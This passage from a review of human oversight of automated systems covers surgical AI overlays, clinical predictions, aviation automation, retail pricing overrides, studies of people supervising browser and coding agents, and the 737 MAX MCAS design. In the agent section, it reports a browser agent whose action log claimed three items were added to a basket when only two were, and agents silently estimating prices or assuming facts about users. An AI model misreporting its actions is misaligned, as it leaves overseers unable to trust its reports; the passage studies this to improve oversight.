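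With the overlay, the share of correct answers rose from 58% to 90% on whether an incision point was safe, and from 70% to 92% on the outline of the gallbladder. The paper's discussion gives slightly different figures, but the improvement is large in both sets.

The test conditions favoured the overlay. The researchers excluded patients with moderate or severe inflammation, whose anatomy is hardest to read. The overlay also marked the zone covered by the safety questions, so a trainee who trusted it completely would usually have been right. The experiment shows that a good overlay can teach trainees where the danger lies, but it doesn't show whether they would notice if the overlay were wrong.

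In *AI-Assisted Recognition of Actual Ureteral and Pancreatic Injuries in Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery*, Ryu, Kamada and colleagues (2026) set a harder task, using recordings of real injuries. They randomly assigned 150 surgeons to watch five videos of bowel surgery with or without an overlay from EUREKA, a deep-learning system that colours organs on the screen. Two videos showed an injury to a ureter (the tube that carries urine from a kidney to the bladder), one showed an injury to the pancreas, and two showed no injury. The surgeons could watch each video only once and had to click when they thought an injury had happened.

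| Injury | Recognised without overlay | Recognised with overlay | Recognised as it happened, without overlay | Recognised as it happened, with overlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ureter, routine operation | 22.7% | 40.0% | 5.3% | 20.0% |
| Ureter, difficult operation | 28.0% | 50.7% | 4.0% | 18.7% |
| Pancreas | 70.7% | 77.3% | 32.0% | 32.0% |

The overlay made a large difference for the ureter. For the pancreas, its effect was statistically significant only among surgeons without an advanced certificate in keyhole surgery. The overlay did not significantly increase false alarms on the videos without injuries.

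EUREKA marks the organ but does not flag injuries to it, so it helps mainly with perception, and the surgeon still has to comprehend what is happening. Even with the overlay, about half or more of the surgeons missed each ureter injury, and no more than one in five recognised it during the 10 to 18 seconds in which it happened. The researchers had told them that some videos contained harmful events, which gave them an advantage over a surgeon at work. The authors' affiliations include Anaut, the company that makes EUREKA.

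Surgeons have more time to check an AI tool when they are planning an operation. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which ten chest surgeons assessed 140 cases with and without AI-built three-dimensional models of the lungs. With the models, they made 41% fewer errors in identifying unusual anatomy and 35% fewer in choosing the operation, and they planned 25% faster.

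The same review reports a study of knee scans that measured both the benefit and the harm of AI support. Forty clinicians assessed 200 cases of possible ligament injury, and AI support raised their average accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%. Automation bias caused 45.5% of the remaining errors, or about 1.6% of all judgements. Following the AI was mostly the right thing to do in this study, because that harm was small compared with the overall gain of more than nine percentage points.

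The largest trial of this kind was Sweden's MASAI trial of AI in routine breast screening. According to Sánchez, it randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with the usual reading. In an earlier analysis of about 80,000 of the women, the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. The trial shows that people and AI can work well together at natural error rates, but it doesn't show how many of the AI's mistakes the radiologists corrected.

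### Nurses and misleading predictions

A person should be most useful when the tool fails on cases that people find easy. In AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), researchers describe their own experiment testing this with 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated from 1 to 10 how concerned they were about each patient. The researchers measured how well these ratings separated emergencies from other cases.

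The participants worked without AI, with a predicted percentage risk of an emergency, with notes highlighting relevant vital signs, or with both. Compared with working without AI, they did 53 to 67% better when the predictions were most accurate and 96 to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading. A 100% drop would mean their ratings no longer separated emergencies from other cases, and a larger drop means they tended to be more worried about the wrong patients.

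The algorithm struggled with some cases that participants handled easily on their own. In principle, they could have corrected it, but its misleading predictions changed their assessments. The researchers' further analysis suggested that participants did not reliably recognise when the AI was wrong, although they were still making an effort and had not deliberately left the decision to it.

Adding notes to a prediction made little difference. Notes without a prediction helped less than a prediction when they were right, but also did less harm when they were wrong. The same may be true of other tools that draw attention to the evidence without giving an answer.

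Nearly all the participants were students, and the most misleading cases were designed as worst cases, so the figures don't represent an ordinary shift. The near-accidents the article describes in a cockpit and a nuclear control room are imagined scenarios, not experiments.

### Surgeons and physicians using language models

Overseeing a language model is a different problem because the overseer has to judge a written argument. Leon and colleagues wrote 15 complex heart-surgery scenarios and had surgeons rate the answers of five models. Leivaditis and colleagues report that o1, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2024, scored highest, with a median of 0.896 out of 1. Across the models, the answers scored 0.920 for understanding of the scenario but only 0.507 for patient safety.

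In a second round, the surgeons saw reference answers written by experts and could change their ratings. They changed 7.57% of the ratings from favourable to unfavourable and 2.59% from unfavourable to favourable. For the five most important criteria, they changed 10.16% from favourable to unfavourable. Leon and colleagues conclude that the surgeons had mainly been too ready to accept plausible but incorrect reasoning.

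The reference answers gave the surgeons independent information that they would not normally have when using such a model. But the surgeons may have deferred to the experts, much as they had deferred to the models. The revisions therefore show that the surgeons' first judgements were unstable, but do not prove that every revised rating was more accurate.

People can also underuse a good model. In a randomised trial described by Sánchez, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written diagnostic cases and those without it scored 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians with access must have rejected some good answers or never obtained them. A hospital that guards only against automation bias could worsen this problem by encouraging doctors to distrust the software.

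### Ultrasound operators who supply the input

In most of these experiments, every participant sees the same image and the same AI output. In a live ultrasound scan, however, the operator who oversees the tool also chooses the images it receives.

*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (Li and Wang, 2026) describes a study by Edström and colleagues in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients with thyroid nodules. The AI model's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator. The operators' own accuracy was 69.8% before they saw the model's assessment and 69.2% afterwards.

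With only five patients, the study cannot rule out a useful benefit or a real harm. But it shows that a tool's published accuracy may not apply to a particular operator. An unskilled operator may give the model poor images and also be less able to recognise the resulting mistake, so operator and model are likely to fail on the same patients.

The study did not introduce errors on purpose. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, no experiment has yet given ultrasound operators deliberately wrong AI advice during a live scan.

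### How mock AI and planted errors affect the results

Researchers plant errors because a good tool makes too few to study. If 2% of overlays were wrong, surgeons would have to judge about 3,550 of them to see 71 wrong ones. But planting errors also changes how people behave.

Someone who sees a tool make an error in every third case has good reason to be suspicious of it. If the tool is wrong only once in 50 cases, the same person will probably reject fewer of its outputs, both right and wrong. Suppose the surgeons who judged the overlays kept their *d*′ of 0.47 but trusted the tool so much that they rejected only 1% of right overlays. Under the standard signal-detection model, they would then reject only about 3% of wrong ones, instead of 39%.

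If surgeons instead stayed as suspicious as they were in the experiment, they would reject about 234 overlays in a set of 1,000 with 20 errors, and only eight of those rejections would be justified. Few surgeons would keep using such a tool. Planting many errors in an experiment can therefore make overseers look better than they would be with a reliable tool, and make the AI look more harmful than it would be in practice.

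Mock errors may also be easier or harder to notice than real ones. Real models often fail on unusual cases or poor images, which people find hard too. A researcher can place an error on an easy image, where an expert has a fair chance of noticing it, or make it so plausible that hardly anyone would notice it.

Participants in a simulation may also take less care than they would at work because no patient can come to harm, or more care because they know that researchers are watching. They also have fewer sources of information than they would at work. Hit rates from such experiments therefore should not be applied directly to an operating theatre. Comparisons within one experiment, such as between inexperienced and experienced radiologists, are more trustworthy because both groups face the same artificial conditions.

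### Pilots monitoring conventional automation

Aviation and human-factors researchers studied these errors long before modern AI. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Esin Kiris had people make navigation decisions with an expert system, a program that follows rules written by people. When it failed, those who had worked with full automation took longer to decide than those who had been making the decisions themselves. They had perceived the relevant information but understood it less well. Participants who kept some control over the decisions lost less awareness, which suggests that passive monitoring caused much of the loss.

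Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested automation bias in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students performed a simulated flying task, some of them with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid. Students without the aid monitored the instruments better than those with it, who missed events it failed to report and followed its wrong recommendations, even when these contradicted instruments they knew to be accurate.

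In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave airline pilots a false engine-fire warning in a simulator. The pilots shut down the engine although other indicators were normal, and some later remembered seeing confirming signs that had never appeared. Telling pilots that they would be accountable for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often, but this was a correlation, and more careful pilots may have felt more accountable in the first place.

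The out-of-the-loop problem may also involve a loss of skill. Stephen Casner and colleagues tested this in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). Sixteen airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Their instrument scanning and manual control were mostly intact, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising instrument failures. An overseer needs these mental skills to notice and diagnose a problem.

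Some evidence suggests a similar loss in medicine. Sánchez cites a study of doctors who had begun to use AI routinely in colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. When they worked without it, they found a precancerous growth in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4% before AI was introduced. The study was a before-and-after comparison without random assignment, so changes in the patients or the workload could explain part of the fall.

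### Controllers and conflict advice

Some software warns air traffic controllers when two aircraft are likely to come too close, or suggests how to separate them. Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman tested a conflict-detection aid in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (2005). When the aid worked, controllers detected conflicts better with it, but when it failed to report a conflict, they did worse than controllers working without it.

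Controllers also reject good advice. In *Will Controllers Accept a Machine That Thinks Like They Think?* (2014), Brian Hilburn, Carl Westin and Clark Borst recorded how controllers solved simulated conflicts and later showed them the same solutions, disguised as advice from a computer. The controllers accepted their own solutions more often than a colleague's different ones, but still rejected some of their own.

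Researchers can study false alarms by having the computer suggest a solution that the controller once judged good enough to use. A controller who rejects it may distrust the computer, or may make different choices on different occasions. In both cases, the rejection does not prove that the suggestion was bad.

### The European study of one pilot in cruise

An airliner's two pilots oversee the automation and each other. Manufacturers have proposed letting one rest during cruise while the other flies alone, an arrangement known as extended minimum-crew operations. A study for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) examined whether this could be as safe as flying with two pilots at the controls.

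In the main experiment of *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025), nine crews flew an Airbus A350 simulator in September 2024. The aircraft's autopilot and warning system are conventional automation. In each run, the captain left the cockpit and the first officer flew alone. In one scenario, a passenger became increasingly ill, and in the other, two hydraulic systems failed in succession. The captain returned about two minutes after the first officer called, but under the procedure could not act or take part in decisions until 15 minutes after the call, to allow for grogginess on waking.

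In eight of the 18 runs, the first officer diverted without waiting for the captain to return and recover. In four of those runs, the crew corrected the choice of airport once the captain was back on duty. Other first officers may have waited too long. One continued towards Iceland after the hydraulic failures, despite the aircraft's instruction to land as soon as possible and other options in the British Isles. Under this arrangement, first officers therefore had to choose between deciding alone and losing time waiting for the captain.

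Working alone also removed a check on simple slips. Seconds after the first hydraulic failure, one pilot accidentally disconnected the autopilot and noticed only because this set off another warning. In 11 of the 18 runs, the captain did not fully follow the 15-minute rule, and many captains started helping with landing calculations, so an organisation could not count on such a rule in a real emergency.

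In the same experiment, the software that calculated landing distance lacked context because it received no data about the hydraulic failure from the aircraft's systems. The crews had to enter the failure by hand, and all of them did. But three crews left out the engines' thrust reversers, which still worked. The software then calculated that they needed a runway of more than 3,400 metres, so they flew to London, about an hour further away. The researchers could not tell whether the omission was a mistake or a deliberate safety margin.

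Pilots' ratings of their own situation awareness differed only slightly between flying alone and flying with the captain back on duty. This is weak evidence that awareness was unaffected, because Endsley's review found that such ratings correlate poorly with measured awareness.

The experiment was too small to estimate how often any of these problems would occur. EASA's *Second Stakeholder Engagement Workshop Minutes of the Meeting* (2024) record that a researcher had warned of this beforehand. All the crews used the single-pilot procedure, so there was no comparison group with two pilots throughout. The crews also knew that something would interrupt the rest period, which made surprise less likely. The captains waited in a briefing room or coffee bar instead of sleeping.

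A second experiment, which EASA also published, examined grogginess, fatigue and boredom in five crews. In *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) report no effect of grogginess on crew performance after an interrupted rest. However, earlier research suggests that grogginess can last up to 35 minutes, and crews in the experiment had difficulty getting back to working as a team.

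The final report concludes that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated". This does not show that the arrangement is unsafe, especially since manufacturers had not given the researchers details of all the systems they planned to add. But the researchers found no technology or procedure that could replace the second pilot's cross-checks, and no system that could detect a pilot's incapacitation as reliably as a colleague can. In one simulation study, pilots took about 90 seconds on average to detect a colleague's incapacitation.

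Subtle incapacitation may be fairly common. In a survey cited in *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025), pilots reported noticing it in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours. The survey did not define the term, so this figure probably includes some cases of severe tiredness.

Several pilots in the A350 experiment wanted software that would recommend an alternative airport based on the weather and landing performance. This would give a lone pilot a second opinion, but the pilot would also have to check the software's advice, with nobody else to notice a mistake. AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025) reported the study's conclusion in June of that year. EASA now plans to focus on developing and evaluating advanced cockpit technology in flights with two pilots, and would consider smaller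 crews only if that technology is shown to make those flights safer.

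## Studies of people overriding or approving operational software

Companies that use software to price clothes, order stock or pack parcels can record what the software recommended, what their staff did instead, and how sales and costs turned out. Their staff also know things that the software doesn't, which is seldom true of participants in an experiment, so field studies can test whether that knowledge improves results in ordinary work. However, these companies don't know which of the software's recommendations are wrong, as researchers do in a laboratory. Most of the evidence on people who supervise AI agents still comes from experiments.

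### How an operational optimiser works

An operational optimiser has three parts. The decision variables are the quantities it sets, such as the discount on each product. The objective is what it maximises or minimises, such as profit. The constraints are limits the plan must stay within, such as the stock available.

Suppose a shop pays €60 for a coat and normally sells it for €100. A forecast predicts 10 sales at full price, 24 at 20% off and 50 at 40% off. The profit would be €400, €480 or nothing, so the optimiser chooses 20% off. If the shop requires the coat to bring in at least €2,500 in revenue, the optimiser has to choose 40% off, even though the shop makes no profit.

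Either answer is best only if the forecast is right. A manager who knows that a rival shop is about to sell off similar coats has a good reason to override the software.

*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes a full-scale pricing system at Zalando, an online fashion retailer. Each week, a forecasting model predicts demand for every product in every country at 15 possible discounts. An optimiser then chooses a discount of between 0 and 70% for each product to maximise profit while meeting a revenue target. Its constraints include guardrails, such as a limit on how much a price can change in a week, which protect the company from drastic changes when a forecast is unreliable.

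### Why companies allow overrides, and why their value is hard to measure

Companies let staff override an optimiser to correct its mistakes and add information it lacks. Zalando's category managers, for example, follow fashion trends that are hard to turn into data. During the period studied, they overrode about 7% of daily prices, on products that brought in about 15% of revenue.

Other staff, called pricing managers, had to approve these overrides. They did so in batches that could contain thousands of products. They checked only whether the overall level of discounts suited the country's business constraints, and did not judge individual prices.

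Comparing the products that staff overrode with the rest can give a wrong estimate of the value of overrides, because staff choose which products to override. Suppose an optimiser's decisions would lose €10 on each of 100 unusual products, and a manager's overrides reduce the loss to €6 each. The other 900 products make €5 each. The overridden products did much worse than the others, even though the manager saved the company €400. The comparison can also overstate the value of overrides, if managers mostly override products that would have sold well anyway.

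Researchers can avoid this selection problem by randomising which overrides take effect, but they still measure only the overrides that people made. If the optimiser set a bad price and nobody noticed, the records contain no override. Field studies therefore rarely produce the hit rates and false-alarm rates that laboratory experiments do.

### Store managers and warehouse packers

Overrides can help when the optimiser's objective leaves out a cost. Van Donselaar and colleagues (2010), in *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, examined orders for 19,417 product-store combinations in five supermarkets. An automated system recommended what to order and when, and managers consistently moved orders from busy days to quieter ones.

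The regression results suggest that the managers' changes improved on the system's advice. The managers took account of the work of handling deliveries and the extra sales from well-stocked shelves, which the system left out. The researchers then built a method that learned from the managers' changes and spread the work more evenly than the managers had, with similar stock levels. The study was observational, so it is weaker evidence about cause than a randomised trial would be.

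Other managers have changed the timing of orders for worse reasons. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), a field experiment, found that store managers constantly postponed orders the system recommended and rushed to place orders it did not, which the paper attributes to behavioural biases. A researcher could not distinguish these managers from the supermarket managers using only a record of overrides, because both groups moved orders to other days. The researcher would also need to know what the changes cost or saved.

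Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, found that workers in the same warehouses had both good and bad reasons for overriding an algorithm. Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, used an optimisation algorithm to tell packers which box to use and how to arrange the items in it. Packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, which increased packing time on average.

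Sun and colleagues distinguish *information deviations*, in which the worker uses information the algorithm lacks to find a better solution, from *complexity deviations*, in which the worker cannot or will not follow the instructions exactly. For example, a packer might use a smaller box because a coat can be squashed, or a larger one because the prescribed arrangement is too awkward to follow.

The researchers used machine learning to predict when packers would switch to a larger box, and changed the instructions for those packages in advance. In a large randomised experiment, this reduced switching from 29.5% to 23.8% of the targeted packages and cut their average packing time by 4.5%. The original algorithm did not account for the difficulty of packing items tightly, so part of what looked like human error came from a gap in the algorithm's objective.

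### Merchants and managers who change stock and prices

Overrides often do harm when the software has a good forecast and a suitable objective. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) report that merchants at a retailer of replacement car parts reduced profitability by 5.77% when they overrode a software tool's stock decisions.

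Overrides increased profitability for products whose sales were still growing and reduced it for mature and declining ones. This is probably because newer products have a short sales history, so the tool has little data and a merchant's knowledge of the market matters more. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of research at another large retailer, similarly reports that managers' overrides improved forecasts when past data was limited or conditions were uncertain, but could make them worse when managers were under pressure from stakeholders or had the wrong incentives.

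People also override good advice out of habit. Until 2007, the fashion retailer Zara set its clearance prices by hand. *Clearance Pricing Optimization for a Fast-Fashion Retailer* (Caro and Gallien, 2011) describes the replacement system, which feeds demand forecasts into a price optimiser, and a controlled trial of it in Belgian and Irish stores in 2008. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) reports that the system increased revenue by almost 6% in the pilot, but that managers too often ignored its recommendations after Zara introduced it more widely in 2010.

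Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca analysed seven clearance campaigns to find out why. Managers had previously judged prices by how soon the stock would run out and had merged price categories to reduce the number of prices they had to set, and many still did so. In countries where Zara owned the stores, each extra week needed to clear the stock raised the estimated probability of an override by 2.3%, and each extra price to set raised it by 6.8%. Franchise managers tended, if anything, to follow the software more when they had more prices to set.

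Zara then showed managers the revenue figure that the software was maximising, which had no significant effect. When Zara also gave them a reference point for judging that figure, the share of recommendations that franchise managers followed increased by 9.5 percentage points from 46.4%, and overall revenue rose. Higher adherence is not always an improvement, because managers may be correcting for a cost that the software missed, but the researchers found no sign of that here.

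A study's length can also affect its result. *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing* describes an experiment in which a pharmacy chain gave local managers authority to set prices. The managers began using it only after two months, and then tended to raise the prices of drugs that were already expensive. A shorter experiment would have suggested that they did not want the authority.

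### Two experiments that blocked overrides at random

The strongest evidence comes from Zalando, where Huelden and colleagues randomly blocked category managers' price changes. Three of the four authors worked for the company. The managers did not know about the first experiment, so they could not change their behaviour in response.

To limit the commercial risk, the researchers included only the half of overrides that looked least promising in the first experiment. They ranked the overrides by comparing the profit margin that Zalando's software predicted at the manager's price with the margin it predicted at the algorithm's price. The experiment covered nearly 33,000 products in 12 countries and lasted 15 days. The second experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days, and blocked overrides whether or not they looked promising.

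| Effect of blocking overrides | Least promising half (first experiment) | All overridden products (second experiment) |
|---|---|---|
| Price | +30% | +14% |
| Sales | −65% | −39% |
| Revenue | −60% | −38% |
| Profit | +237% | No significant change |

The managers could only lower prices, so blocking their overrides raised prices and reduced sales. In the first experiment, this greatly increased profit. The percentage increase was large partly because the overridden products had been making little money, and one group had been losing money.

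The overrides were poor partly because a category manager set the same discount in every country, while the algorithm set a separate one for each. A manager might choose a sensible discount for Germany and apply it in Italy, where the product was selling well without it. Using one discount made the work manageable but discarded information that the software had.

In the second experiment, good and bad overrides roughly cancelled out. The researchers split the overrides at the median of the predicted ranking. Blocking the better half reduced profit, and blocking the worse half appeared to increase it, though the increase was not statistically significant.

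Zalando's own software had predicted which overrides would do well, so the better half cannot have succeeded only because managers had information the software lacked. Huelden and colleagues believe that guardrails explain much of the difference. Managers could make large price changes, but the guardrails prevented the optimiser from doing so even when the forecast supported it. Some overrides may therefore have succeeded because managers were allowed to break a rule, rather than because they knew more.

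Both experiments also measured profit for only about two weeks. A deep discount that clears unwanted coats in October may save the company from selling them at a loss in January, and neither experiment would have counted that saving.

### Giving the same weight to good and bad information

Even people with valuable private information may not use it well. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, propose that people tend to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, and give their own the same weight every time:

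final prediction = *w* × own prediction + (1 − *w*) × algorithm's prediction

Suppose a shop manager always uses a *w* of 0.5, and the software predicts 100 sales each week. One week the manager knows about a local festival and correctly expects 200 sales, but orders the average, 150, and the shop runs out. The next week the manager has no special information and guesses 140, but the software is right. The manager orders 120, which is too much. The manager relied on the software too much in the first week and too little in the second, so telling them to trust it more would help in the second week but hurt in the first.

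*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes that the company instead ask people how much the algorithm should adjust its prediction for facts that only they know. In the festival week the manager would answer "100 more", and in the ordinary week "no change". The paper proves, for a simplified model, that this gives more accurate predictions than asking people for their own forecasts, because those forecasts contain random error.

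Companies can also build some of their staff's judgement into software. *Automating the B2B Salesperson* studied an aluminium retailer whose salespeople set a price for each request. They could judge how much a client would pay, but often made different decisions in the same circumstances. The researchers built a model of the salespeople from their past prices, and Huelden and colleagues report that its recommendations increased profits in a field experiment. Like the method that learned from supermarket managers, the model applies people's usual judgement more consistently than they do. People would still have to supply facts that seldom come up, such as a client's plan to close a factory.

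### Supervising an agent that uses a web browser

An agent's result is harder to check than an optimiser's price, which a manager can compare with what they know about the product, because it depends on dozens of smaller choices, many of which the overseer never sees. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied this problem using Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. It displays its plan, a description of each step and screenshots, and requests approval before irreversible actions. The researchers ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

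In the first study, participants supervised three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six of them, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Only half of the affected participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer.

The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the ticket price. Only two participants noticed, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching. All the participants knew where they lived, but the others could not use this private information because they did not realise that the agent had made an assumption about it.

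Another participant believed the agent's log of its own actions, which listed three items as added to an online shopping basket, but the basket contained only two.

For the final study, the researchers designed a display that listed each task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. Twelve new participants judged completed runs by a version of the agent that used GPT-5, and half of the agent's answers were wrong. Participants' overall accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the old one, which is not a meaningful difference in such a small study.

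The published averages imply that participants rejected 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display, a hit rate of 54%. The small difference in accuracy came entirely from false alarms, which fell from two with the old display to none with the new one. The new display helped participants find errors faster, in about 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their confidence averaged 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one.

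Participants often checked parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. In an earlier study in the series, several had accepted wrong answers because the agent's steps looked reasonable. The green tick beside each completed requirement in the new display may also have reassured them. The researchers prepared the display by hand from the agent's reasoning, so if the agent wrongly reported meeting a requirement, the display still showed a tick.

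### Supervising a coding agent

Code is useful for testing oversight because researchers can establish whether it works. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had an obvious defect that made the supplied checks fail, and in the remaining two it had a silent defect that broke a requirement but did not make the checks fail. The instructions included a warning that the checks covered only basic functions.

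Participants readily identified the obvious defects but fixed only 28 of 71 silent ones (39%). They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 solutions that still had a silent defect.

Most of them had tried to check the code. The researchers traced how far each attempt got.

| Stage reached with a silent defect | Number of tasks (out of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the supplied checks | 65 |
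| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects through less targeted checking. They most often missed defects early on, when they reran the supplied example or asked the agent to "check" its own code. In one task, the program had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the example would not necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. In five cases, participants produced evidence of a defect but did not recognise what it meant.

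These overseers had the task's full requirements, so missing information does not explain the result. Skill explains part of it, as beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Time also mattered. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it.

After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed. They then fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%, mainly because they targeted their checks better and interpreted the results better. Their confidence did not become more accurate. An obvious failure may also have made people more careful for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when a correct solution came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it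 is only suggestive.

The defects varied greatly in difficulty. Participants fixed 8% of the defects in one task and 75% in another, so the 39% average depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Some participants also said they would have checked more if the work had mattered.

### Coding agents in everyday use

*SWE-chat* (2026) examined developers' real work with coding agents, with real stakes and naturally occurring errors. In 41% of cases, agents wrote more than 99% of the code that developers saved to their projects. Code written almost entirely by agents introduced security weaknesses at about 3.8 times the rate of code written by people alone, and 3.2 times the rate of code that people and agents wrote together. An automated scanner counted the weaknesses.

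This suggests that developers let many unsafe patterns through, but the comparison again has a selection problem. People choose which work to hand over completely, and they may do so more often for quick experiments where security matters little to them. The comparison cannot separate the effect of weaker oversight from that of this choice. A researcher could separate the two by randomly assigning similar tasks to different levels of involvement, as Zalando did with its price changes.

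### Whether agents wear down their overseers

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues more broadly that using agents gradually weakens the abilities people need to oversee them. An agent produces plans, messages and actions faster than a person can review them, and keeps asking for permission to continue. Users develop "approval fatigue" and stop reading what they approve. They also lose skill from lack of practice, as Bainbridge warned. Developers often train models on people's feedback, so careless approval of mistakes could teach later models that those mistakes were acceptable.

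This position paper draws on other people's research, and some parts of its argument are better supported than others. The experiments with agents show that people can approve work without examining the details that matter. In interviews Dissanayake and colleagues held before their experiment, one regular AI user described their own coding skills as "getting rusty".

A lasting decline in skill is harder to establish. In the coding experiment, people with more experience of agents were no better or worse at fixing silent defects than people with less, and participants as a whole improved after one round of feedback. But the experiment compared different people at one time. Detecting a gradual loss of skill would require testing the same people repeatedly over months of using agents.

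## Aviation accidents and incidents

Accident investigators can often establish, second by second, what an automatic system measured, what it did and how the crew responded. Their reports show how people oversee automation in real danger, which experiments cannot show. However, none of the systems in the cases below used machine learning. The flight-control software of the Boeing 737 MAX and the autopilot of the Airbus A330 followed rules engineers had written. The Air Current, an aviation news service, describes Garmin's Autoland as deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same actions.

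The difficulties that crews faced in these cases also apply to AI tools. Handling several alerts at once, or taking over without warning, is equally hard whether engineers wrote the system's rules or fitted them to data. A false input can mislead either kind of system.

Failure rates and types of failure do not carry over from aviation automation to AI tools. An engineer can read a written rule and work out when it will misfire, which is rarely possible with a neural network. Ong, Merle and colleagues add in *Flight rules for clinical AI* that designers gave earlier aviation automation explicit failure modes and standard alerts, whereas a language model can be wrong in a confident tone. This contrast is generally fair, but the 737 MAX crews received many alerts, none of which identified the fault.

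### One faulty sensor on the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push its nose up at a high angle of attack, which is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. According to the *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, Boeing designed software called MCAS to make the aircraft handle like its predecessors.

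*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) based on preliminary accident findings, describes how MCAS originally worked. The software operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps fully retracted. If the reading from one angle-of-attack sensor exceeded a threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, to push the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. If the reading was still above the threshold five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

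Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with its left sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than its right one. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The pilots reversed this, but about five seconds later MCAS did it again. They then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, during which MCAS did not work. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered every push, but the last few only partly, and the aircraft crashed into the sea. All 189 people on board died.

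In Endsley's terms, the failure began with perception. The software only compared a number with a threshold and had no model of the flight that could indicate a stall was unlikely. Other evidence was available on board. The left and right sensors disagreed for the whole flight, as did the airspeed and altitude displays on the two sides. The pilots also kept trimming the nose back up, a sign that they did not want it down, but under the software's rule this only delayed the next nose-down command.

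Boeing redesigned MCAS to catch most bad sensor inputs itself, whereas the original software depended on the crew to catch them. When two sensors disagree widely, software cannot tell which is wrong, but the disagreement is a good reason for it to do nothing. According to Flightradar24's *Indonesian investigators release final Lion Air 610 crash report*, MCAS now activates only if both sensors agree, acts only once in response to a false reading, and never pushes harder than the pilots can counter with the control column.

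### What Boeing assumed about the pilots

Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake. It classified this hazard as "major", a category for remote events that might reduce control or increase the crew's workload. The more serious categories, "hazardous" and "catastrophic", would have brought stricter design requirements. The "major" classification depended on how the pilots would respond.

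NTSB investigators found that Boeing assumed pilots would readily recognise the stabiliser's movement, counter it with the normal controls and act immediately to relieve the force on the control column. Boeing also assumed that if the movement continued, pilots would treat it as a runaway stabiliser and follow the memorised procedure, which includes switching off the stabiliser's electric motor. US certification guidance allowed these assumptions. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* says that the guidance gave pilots three seconds to respond and that the Lion Air crew took longer.

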